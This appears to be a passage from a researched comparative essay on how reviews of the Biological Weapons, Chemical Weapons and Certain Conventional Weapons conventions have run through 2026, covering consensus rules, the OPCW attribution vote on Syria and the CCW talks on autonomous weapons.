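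Governments also disagree about what to verify. In February 2026 the United States proposed limiting the new group to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations wanted it to cover more. Some pointed to other prohibitions in the treaty, such as the ban on helping anyone else acquire the weapons, and others wanted checks on whether members were sharing technology under Article X. Most suppliers would find these checks very hard to accept because their export decisions would come under review.

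In August a Dutch diplomat coordinating the talks offered wording that drew on the prohibitions in Article I. Delegates agreed on almost all of the sub-paragraphs about what the new group might discuss, but none of them had accepted inspections.

### Missing the deadline

The group came close to an early result in 2024. Its chair, Meyer, proposed a special conference in 2025 to adopt the two mechanisms without waiting for the rest of the package. The idea had gained a lot of support, but on the second-to-last evening of the December session, Russia said that it read the mandate differently. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, argued for the opposite reading in a joint paper. They could perhaps have convened a conference anyway, but by past practice they would still have needed consensus to adopt anything.

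In December 2025 the group ran out of time to finish its report. When the session closed, delegates had reached the top of page 21 of a 29-page draft, and Meyer estimated they had agreed on about half the text. Guthrie complains that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it.

The annual meeting that followed, on 15 December, ended after one of its three planned days. Russia has objected since 2022 to how observers take part in these meetings, so members have not been able to adopt rules of procedure. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) shows that 119 delegations attended but could not agree on the rules or the programme of work. They set the dates for 2026 and used the remaining days to agree on further changes to the working group's draft. From the 2022 review conference to the end of 2025, members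 had no proper discussion of the convention's finances or the support unit's annual reports.

This has affected the design of the new mechanisms. Many governments would like the annual meeting to supervise them and take decisions, so that mistakes can be corrected without a five-year wait. Others want to keep that power for the review conference. In February 2026 delegates discussed what would happen if a review conference could not agree on, say, who should sit on the science committee. The mechanism might stall until the following review, or the next annual meeting might take over, as it did in 2017. They also disagreed about whether the mechanisms should continue until a review conference ends them or need renewal every time. Because decisions are made by consensus, a single objection could end a mechanism that needs renewal or preserve one that continues by default. Under the draft that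 Meyer read out in August, according to a United Nations transcript, the review conference would "decide on the renewal" of the science mechanism's mandate, so the mechanism would depend on renewal, as the support unit does.

Members met for two extra sessions in 2026, in February and August. Meyer marked agreed text in green and text agreed only in informal talks in yellow. Together the two colours covered about 75 per cent of the draft after the February session and 93.5 per cent after the August one. These figures somewhat overstate the progress, because Meyer said in February that the remaining text might be the hardest part. Green text is also provisional, so if members do not adopt the whole report, none of them is bound by the paragraphs already agreed.

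The August session began badly, with objections to the first yellow paragraph that Meyer tried to turn green and then to several others. He asked delegates why governments sent diplomats to informal talks if they then refused the results. He told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody," and adjourned early. Work went better once delegates split into small groups, although delegations with only one person in Geneva could not follow them all. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also credits the small groups with measurable progress, especially on the science mechanism.

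Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that objected in recent sessions to a package the vast majority supported. By 2026 the United States was also isolated on several points. Besides the dispute over donors, it wanted to delete references to geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. The slow pace also meant that expertise was lost, because diplomats change posts every few years. Guthrie noticed in February that perhaps only a handful of people in the room had taken the training on scientific advice that outside groups organised before the 2022 review, and that the lack of training was evident in the debate.

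### The last session, and what goes to the 2027 review

After August the group had five of its sixty working days left. It opened its last session in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI and other advances were making biology's destructive capability more accessible, and urged delegates to reach consensus on the report within the week. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* lists the science mechanism, better cooperation and a path towards stronger compliance among the recommendations still under discussion. Blick's *L'IA facilite le développement des armes biologiques, avertit l'ONU* (2026) emphasises that verification was being discussed again, some twenty years after the United States blocked it.

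The session was due to end on 11 December. The annual meeting was to follow from 14 to 16 December and set dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. If the group adopts a report, that conference will decide, again by consensus, whether to create the two mechanisms and the new group on compliance, and how much to enlarge the support unit. Meyer said in August that the text should let the conference put decisions into effect at once, warning that if it only started another process, members might have to wait for the following review, in 2032.

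Bencini told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events doubts that many governments would then pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates had privately begun to wonder about using a different treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, as a basis for scientific advice and for investigating alleged attacks. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so its members could set up a science panel without negotiating a matching cooperation fund. Whatever happens to the report, the convention will keep its staff only if the 2027 conference renews the support unit's mandate.

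## The Chemical Weapons Convention: growth by vote between reviews

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has a permanent organisation, the OPCW, and its members can outvote a state that objects. At a special session in June 2018, they voted to give the OPCW a major new power, to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The review conference five months later could not agree on a report.

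### A treaty whose members can vote

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW three parts. All members meet every year in the Conference of the States Parties. They elect 41 members to an Executive Council, which supervises the work between those sessions. A Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors.

Under paragraph 18 of the article, members of the Conference should settle matters of substance by consensus as far as possible. If they can't, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and keeps looking for agreement. After that, a decision passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it. Abstentions do not count, and there is no second test like the NPT's. The Executive Council's rule is stricter because a decision needs two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

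Any member can also request a special session between scheduled meetings. If a third of the membership supports the request, the session must normally open within 30 days.

The two-thirds rule also applies to the reviews held every five years, but members have never used it to adopt a review's final document. CBW Events (2023) describes deciding matters of substance by consensus as past practice at these reviews.

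### The plans of 2003

The first review, in April and May 2003, found that many members had neglected their duties under Article VII, which had applied from the start. It requires each member to write the treaty's bans into national law, with criminal penalties, and to appoint a national authority to deal with the OPCW. A state without such laws may be unable to prosecute someone who makes a chemical weapon on its territory. Of the 151 members, 115 had told the organisation they had a national authority, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2003), but far fewer had complete laws.

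The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2003) reported that more than twenty members raised the problem in their speeches. The review agreed that the next annual session would adopt an action plan on national laws, and it recommended a second plan to bring in the 43 states that had not joined. Members had not taken similar steps on either subject before, although earlier annual sessions had repeatedly urged non-members to join.

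The annual session adopted the plan on national laws on 24 October, less than six months after the review. The OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003) created no new obligation, but it gave members a deadline of November 2005 to have the laws they already owed under the convention in place. The Secretariat would help any state that asked, and the Conference would check progress in 2004 and again in 2005.

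| Date | Members | Members whose laws covered all key areas |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 145 | 39 (27%) |
| October 2003 | 154 | 51 (33%) |
| November 2004 | 166 | 52 (31%) |
| October 2005 | 174 | 59 (34%) |
| July 2012 | 188 | 88 (47%) |
| July 2025 | 193 | 130 (67%), by criteria revised in 2013 |

The plan missed its target by a wide margin. The number of states with complete laws rose by twelve in the year to October 2003, before the plan existed, and by only eight in the following two years. The OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) attributes the delays to a shortage of experienced legal drafters, changes of government and crowded parliamentary calendars. Rapid growth in membership also kept the percentage of members with complete laws almost unchanged.

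Members nevertheless recorded "the success of the plan of action" in a published OPCW decision that November. They had some grounds for this, since by October 2005 the Secretariat had proposed or commented on 152 draft laws, up from 36 two years earlier, and had made 65 visits to help governments. Some of those drafts presumably became law later and account for part of the rise to 88 states by 2012 (OPCW, *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII*, 2012). Governments were also under pressure from the UN Security Council, which in April 2004 had ordered all states to pass laws to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons away from terrorists.

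The membership plan is just as hard to assess. The October 2003 session, covered in an American diplomatic cable that the news site Scoop republished, approved both plans. Twenty states joined the convention in the next two years, compared with eleven in the nearly two and a half years before. Some of the most important additions had other causes. Libya joined in 2004 as part of giving up its weapons programmes, and Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. Only four UN members remain outside: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

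The second review, in 2008, adopted a report by consensus but mostly asked the Council and the Secretariat to continue existing work. The third, in 2013, asked the Secretariat to analyse members' progress on national laws every year and to tailor its help to each country. In the same year, members replaced the old criteria, which they considered obsolete, with seven basic measures that every state needs. The Secretariat still sends a questionnaire each year because of the 2013 review's request. In 2025, 136 members answered it, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). By then, 166 members had reported at least some legislation.

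The Chemical Weapons Convention's reviews could assign work to an organisation with lawyers, a budget and an annual meeting to report to. The BWC had no comparable staff to follow up when its reviews urged members to submit their data forms.

### Syria, Salisbury and the vote of June 2018

OPCW inspectors investigated many reports of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, but their Fact-Finding Mission had a mandate only to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify the attackers. The investigators held Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the use of sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They blamed the Islamic State group for other attacks.

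Russia, Syria's ally, stopped the Council from renewing the investigation's mandate in late 2017. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that Russian vetoes also blocked several attempts to replace it. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, called the lack of attribution a "major gap".

In March 2018 a former Russian spy and his daughter fell ill from a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain and ten other governments asked for a special session of the Conference, which met in The Hague on 26 and 27 June.

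The British draft had 30 co-sponsors. McLeish recounts in *Chemical weapons* that opponents proposed five amendments and lost every vote by more than three to one. The decision passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Supporters cast 77 per cent of the votes but were fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members.

The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) gave the organisation two new tasks. The Secretariat was to identify the perpetrators of past and future chemical attacks in Syria where the Fact-Finding Mission found that chemical weapons had likely been used and the joint investigation had not already reported on the case. Any member investigating a chemical attack on its own territory could also ask the Director-General for experts to help identify those responsible.

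Russia argued that only the Security Council could attribute attacks to states, because attribution is part of its power to take coercive measures. Iran argued that the treaty had never given the Secretariat this role. Some opponents thought members would have to amend the treaty first. Supporters relied on Article VIII, which lets the Conference decide on "any questions, matters or issues" related to the treaty and makes it responsible for reviewing compliance.

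The treaty does not mention attribution, so the opponents had a point, but the wording of Article VIII is very broad. The choice of procedure also decided the outcome, because a single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the CWC. If members had needed an amendment, Russia or Syria could have blocked it alone.

### Two reviews without a report

The dispute resumed that autumn over the 2019 budget, which included the new work. In October the Council voted 27 to 5 in favour, with 8 abstentions, one vote short of the 28 needed to pass it. The annual Conference, whose voting rule is easier to meet, passed the budget in November by 99 votes to 27. The Moscow Times (2018) noted that members had never voted on a budget before. Members also rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a proposal by Russia and China for a working group to examine how to carry out the June decision.

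The fourth review opened the next day, 21 November. The June decision had asked the Director-General to give the review options for strengthening the Secretariat, but delegations spent much of the time arguing about the decision itself. McLeish describes three groups: supporters, opponents, and a quiet group that either had no strong views or saw no way to bring the others together. After six meetings of the main committee, its Polish chair reported that members had provisionally agreed on many paragraphs but still had a "fundamental divergence of views" on others.

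The conference's president, Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, circulated his own text the day before the conference closed. It described the recent uses of chemical weapons as still subject to "debate and contention". Overnight talks produced no agreement, and he issued the text as his personal report. France then read a declaration on behalf of 57 states, calling the return of chemical weapons the most alarming development they faced. Russia read another on behalf of 26, blaming the treaty's troubles on politicisation.

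Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, called the failure to agree on a final document a "negative political signal" but the funding for attribution a "notable gain". The funding had more practical effect, because investigators needed it to start work and did not need a final document.

Members prepared unusually thoroughly for the fifth review, meeting 22 times between June 2022 and April 2023. The review opened on 15 May 2023 and lasted only five days. Jakob, in *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, reports that members reached or nearly reached consensus on several subjects, including inspections of the chemical industry, staff terms and counterterrorism. They could not agree on how to describe Syria's violations. Rozei (2023), in *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*, writes that Russia and Syria objected to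 any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons, while many other governments would not accept a report that left it out. The committee chair's statement, published by the OPCW (2023), repeated the phrase "fundamental divergence of views" from five years earlier.

The president, Henk Cor van der Kwast of the Netherlands, announced on the fourth day that there would be no substantive document. According to CBW Events, the factual report that members adopted simply records that they did not reach consensus.

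Before the conference, some governments had considered a vote on the final document, but nobody forced one, and Jakob notes that several delegations were glad. Supporters of a vote could not have been certain of winning it. PRIF's *The Pursuit of Consensus* (2023) reports that Russia received 45 of 111 valid votes in a secret ballot for a regional vice-chair, more than the third needed to block a decision. But governments may behave differently when they vote in public on Syria's conduct, and only eleven states joined Russia's closing statement.

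### What the investigators found

The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team of about ten specialists to carry out the June 2018 decision. Syria refused to let the team in, so the investigators relied on witness interviews, samples, munition fragments, satellite images and advice from outside experts.

The decision had named two places where nobody had yet identified the attackers. In April 2020 the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. A year later it attributed a chlorine attack at Saraqib in February 2018 to the same air force. In January 2023 it reached the same conclusion about Douma, near Damascus, where chlorine killed 43 people in April 2018. In its fourth report, in February 2024, the team blamed the Islamic State group for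 a mustard gas attack at Marea in 2015.

The team is not a court and cannot punish anyone, but members acted on its findings in April 2021, when the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW. The Trench points out that members had never before used this power in the treaty's 24 years, and that opponents did not outnumber supporters in any region.

Rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. In August 2025 the OPCW was still checking Syria's original declaration because it had found many gaps and inconsistencies over eleven years (OPCW, 2025). In July 2026 the Executive Council restored the country's rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (Euronews, 2026). The Council decided by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and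 privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency.

### Knockout chemicals and the vote of 2021

Members also used a vote to settle a disagreement about what the treaty allows. The CWC permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which plainly covers police use of tear gas. It was less clear whether police could spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as relatives of the painkiller fentanyl, to make people unconscious.

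The danger became obvious in October 2002, when Russian forces pumped such a chemical into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. People in a crowded room inhale very different amounts, so the same release can knock one person out and kill another. Critics also worried that a state could develop these aerosols for its police and then use them in war.

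Reviews had discussed the subject without resolving it. In 2013 CBW Events reported that some delegations had hesitated to raise it at earlier reviews because no outcome would win immediate consensus. The president's text in 2018 mentioned these chemicals, but members never adopted the text.

In December 2021 the annual Conference decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists 152 participating members, so more than half supported the decision, and it would have passed even under the NPT's stricter rule.

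This resembles the BWC's additional understandings, except that ten states voted against it and can say they never accepted the interpretation. Members can also add chemicals to the treaty's control lists by a simplified procedure, as they did in 2019 with the family of nerve agents used in Salisbury.

### Whether voting does more harm than good

After the June 2018 vote, Russia's G.V. Kalamanov warned that such initiatives would politicise and divide the OPCW (*Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, 2018). Syria had an obvious interest in making the same complaint, but some of the critics did not. India voted against the decision, although it said it wanted to strengthen the treaty (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK*, 2018). Malaysia called the decision a "rushed job". In November 2025, China was still arguing that growing division threatened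 the tradition of consensus (China Daily, *China calls for multilateralism in ban on chemical weapons*, 2025).

Later events give the critics some support. Members voted on a budget they used to pass by consensus, and both reviews since June 2018 have failed because of disputes over Syria and attribution. Voting has also left Russia without a seat on the Executive Council. In November 2026 it lost its fourth election in a row, with 46 votes, to Poland and Estonia, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Telyashev (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*, reports the Russian ambassador's complaint that a single political bloc now holds more than a third of the Council's seats. If he is right, that bloc could stop any substantive decision, because the Council needs the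 votes of two-thirds of all its members to make one.

Supporters of voting reply that the members were already divided before the June vote. Russia had used its veto the year before to end the joint investigation, and in April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian military agents near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to hack its networks. If the Conference had insisted on consensus, Syria could have blocked an inquiry into attacks by its own forces.

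Cooperation has also survived better than the critics feared. The treaty had 193 members in both 2018 and July 2025, so none of the 24 states that lost the vote had left. In 2023, under OPCW inspection, the United States destroyed the last chemical weapons that any member had declared. That year the organisation also opened a new laboratory and training centre, with voluntary contributions from 56 members. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, said the common ground members found during the failed 2023 review had helped guide their later talks.

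The reply is the stronger argument on this evidence. Voting may have kept members from agreeing on two final documents, but the 2008 and 2013 reviews had produced consensus reports without creating anything as significant as the investigation team. But voting did not make the losing side comply. Syria kept the investigators out while the old government was in power, and Russia still calls their work illegitimate.

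## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: new protocols, and thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the only one of the five treaties whose members have adopted new protocols or amendments at a review. They banned blinding lasers at the first review in 1995, and tightened the rules on landmines when it resumed in 1996. But they have adopted no protocol since 2003, and the strongest bans on landmines and cluster munitions are in separate treaties negotiated elsewhere by frustrated governments. In November 2026 members had to decide whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator stepping in.

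### A treaty with room for more protocols

The main text of the CCW, which dates from 1980, contains almost no rules about weapons. The rules are in its protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two of these but can ignore the rest.

| Protocol | Subject | How members adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect | With the treaty in 1980 |
| II | Landmines and booby traps | With the treaty; amended by the first review in 1996 |
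| III | Incendiary weapons | With the treaty |
| IV | Blinding lasers | At the first review in 1995 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | At an annual meeting in 2003, after work that the 2001 review began |

Under Article 8, any member can propose another protocol in writing at any time, without waiting for a review. The UN Secretary-General then consults the other members, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains in a briefing for governments. If a majority of at least eighteen agrees, he must call a conference. Adopting the protocol is harder, because the conference has to do so "in the same manner as this Convention", which negotiators adopted by consensus. Members have since made nearly all their decisions by consensus, including those on their agendas.

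This design should make agreement easy, because a government that dislikes a protocol can stay out and let the others adopt it. Governments have often blocked proposals anyway, presumably because once many countries have banned a weapon, it is harder for any country to justify using it.

### What the first two reviews added

France asked for the first review because of landmines, which were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. Delegates met in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 and reached agreement on laser weapons but not on mines.

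Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and bans supplying them to others. It does not cover rangefinders and similar equipment that may damage eyes by accident. Several countries had been developing blinding lasers, and a Chinese company had shown a portable one at arms fairs that year. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy a few weeks before the conference. In an advocacy paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross cites the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before its use becomes widespread. Blinding lasers were a fairly easy case, though, since no army yet depended on them.

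Armies did depend on landmines, and delegates met twice more in Geneva before they adopted an amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996. It banned anti-personnel mines that metal detectors cannot find and required those scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct. It also applied to civil wars, where much of the harm was happening. But armies could still lay long-lived mines by hand in fenced and guarded areas, and governments could delay complying with some of the new rules for nine years.

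At the second review, in December 2001, members amended the convention so that all of it covers civil wars, though the amendment binds only the states that ratified it. Members also set up a group of experts to study explosive remnants of war, meaning shells, bombs and other munitions left unexploded after the fighting. A year later, members told the group at their annual meeting to negotiate "an instrument" on the subject, without specifying whether it would be binding. They adopted the result as Protocol V in November 2003.

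Protocol V makes whoever controls an area after a war responsible for clearing it, and asks armies to record what they fired and where. Many of these duties apply only as far as feasible. Members meet every year to discuss the protocol, and the United Nations (2025) lists the national reports they submit.

The second review conference started work that led to a protocol, but members needed two annual meetings to finish it. Without those meetings, they would have had to wait until the next review in 2006.

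### Landmines and cluster munitions leave the convention

Many governments thought the landmine rules of 1996 were far too weak. In October of that year, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a total ban that nobody had yet negotiated. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. Even so, 122 governments signed the Ottawa treaty that December.

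Its members, now about 160, have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States never joined. Five members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) withdrew in the winter of 2025–26 because they felt threatened and wanted mines for their own defence.

CCW members went on discussing other kinds of mine, mainly those aimed at vehicles. At the 2006 review, the Austrian delegate regretted that they had not agreed on a protocol "after five years of intensive work", according to the United Nations record of the meeting.

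The same review refused to open negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode and then act much like landmines. Israel had fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon that summer. Sweden and about two dozen other governments wanted a negotiating mandate, while China, Russia and the United States were among the opponents. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start its own process.

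Norway followed the Canadian example closely. Forty-six governments promised in Oslo in February 2007 to finish a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans nearly all of these weapons, but the largest producers again did not join.

The United States dropped its opposition to negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW in 2007, once it was clear that the Norwegian initiative would go ahead without it, and CCW members began work on their own protocol. The draft before the 2011 review would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The United States argued that this would at least restrict the countries that held most of the world's stocks and were not bound by the Oslo treaty.

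About fifty governments, most of them members of the Oslo treaty, rejected the draft on the final evening. They argued that it would give legal cover to weapons they had already banned, and that states should not adopt a humanitarian rule weaker than an existing one. This time the blocking states were mostly small and medium-sized countries defending a strict rule against a looser one. It is hard to judge how much was lost by rejecting the draft, which might have eliminated many old and unreliable weapons but would have allowed states to keep newer ones.

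### From informal talks to a set of elements

Autonomous weapons came up soon afterwards. In the spring of 2013 a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, called for a pause in their development, and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign formed the previous October, launched publicly in London. That November, CCW members agreed to hold four days of informal talks in May 2014. They held two more rounds, in 2015 and 2016. Moving the issue to the CCW suited almost everyone at first. The CCW had the right military and legal experts, its members included the main military powers, and governments that did not want new rules knew they could block them there.

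The 2016 review turned these talks into a formal group of governmental experts, open to all members. The UN cancelled the group's first session because members were so late in paying their contributions. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. The principles largely restated what governments already accepted.

The group then tried and failed to agree on recommendations for the 2021 review. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that India and Cuba in particular opposed most of the draft, so the Belgian chair could issue it only as his own summary. The review therefore had little to build on, and gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022.

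An annual meeting did more in November 2023, when it gave the group until the end of 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to draft the parts of a possible agreement, while governments left open whether it would be a treaty.

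The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was already good enough to start negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 countries supported this view. That count comes from Automated Decision Research, which belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, but the 2025 statement is public and names its supporters.

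The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair. The report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by its operator. It excludes systems for which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. A missile that flies itself to a building an officer has chosen would presumably not count.

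Under the agreed elements, states should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. Users should limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation, and should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. States should guard against biased data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

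These are sensible instructions, but they mostly apply existing law to a new kind of weapon. The ICRC pointed out that the experts had not agreed on any specific ban. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict. The second ban had wide support but was cut from the final report. One person close to the talks called the process "death by a thousand paper cuts", and American and Russian delegates had pressed for many of the cuts.

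Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report does not reflect all the progress the group made, but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The Seventh Review Conference, due to open in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide whether members would negotiate one.

### A conference without an agenda

The CCW's ordinary meetings were already in trouble. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the annual meeting of November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

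A year later, Russia objected to the European Union's role as an observer. The EU is not a party to the CCW, although all 27 of its member states are. It has taken part as an observer since the first review conference in 1995, and since 2022 it has regularly used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia had raised similar objections at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention.

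In the week before the review, members held their yearly meetings on Protocol V and on the landmine protocol. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes Russia's conditions for accepting an agenda. Observers would speak in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any member complained that an observer had broken this rule, the whole slot would end.

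Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany objected that it would take away the chair's powers, and the United States, Britain and Panama also had problems with it. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

Russia blocked the agenda again when the review opened on the Monday, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The review's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, moved the discussion into informal meetings, where delegates could negotiate without an agreed agenda. But those meetings excluded observers, so Russia got much of what it wanted on observers. The European Union was among those excluded, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

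The consensus rule therefore gave Russia some influence before anyone had discussed weapons. Russia could trade its agreement on procedure for something else, or use up time at a conference that lasted only five days.

### What governments wanted

Members considered three main proposals. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, compares them with the final decision.

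| Text | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029; report to the 2031 review | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference documents | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
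| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued in a paper dated 4 November that governments could put a non-binding text into practice at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and could revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is reasonable, given how long treaty amendments take. The United States also had an interest in keeping its options open, since the Pentagon had set up a command for autonomous warfare in October.

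Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said it was "premature" to develop restrictions or bans, as EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported.

The seven states with the fastest timetable were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Their proposal, published in October, did not name any weapons to ban (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They wanted to settle that during the negotiation, and argued that more discussion beforehand would only repeat the last decade. The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General also wanted binding rules within a year.

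The European Union asked for an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open because its members disagreed. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol, France preferred a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument". Russia was the most obstructive government that week, but two EU diplomats told Politico, whose report Stanciuc summarises, that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States also resisted binding rules.

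### How the text shrank

By midweek a clear majority supported the proposal for a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, and is openly disappointed, but he follows the changes in wording closely.

On Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The text would add new rules only "where necessary" and otherwise clarify existing law.

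A new draft on Friday afternoon suggested a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. During the night the majority gave this up in steps, moving first to a plain protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

By about 2:00 a.m., the draft had been cut to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", by consensus. Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors had heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30, negotiators had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions". They announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

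A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries wanting binding rules had softened their position because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. The expert group's existing mandate ended in 2026, so without an agreement it would have had no mandate for 2027. That put more pressure on the states that wanted the talks to continue than on those that would not have minded if they ended.

Under the decision, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", building on the elements of September 2026. It will look at how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states carry out that law, and whether states need to codify or develop it further. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

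The group will meet for ten days in 2027, starting on 1 March, at an estimated cost of $348,700. Its chair will brief the annual meeting that November, and the report is due at the 2028 meeting. Members also agreed to add one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention, because of the extra work.

### Whether members completed a review

Early accounts of the conference conflict on whether members adopted a final declaration, the part of a review's outcome in which they normally assess the treaty and restate their commitments. EconoTimes reported on the Friday afternoon that they had. Its source was the UN's draft report, which already described the declaration as adopted on 20 November. But the talks went on for about twelve more hours, and UN staff usually write such drafts in advance, as if everything will go to plan.

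The version that the UN later posted as adopted is a better guide. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They left out the opening part of the declaration because they could not agree on it, and did not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. The document does not explain why or name any country that objected.

The conference adopted a final document with a cut-down declaration and a mandate on autonomous weapons, but it did not carry out the review that was supposed to be its main business. The same thing happened at the 1995 NPT conference, where members made the treaty permanent but failed to review it. In both cases, delegations put their effort into the one decision they could not postpone.

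### Progress or delay

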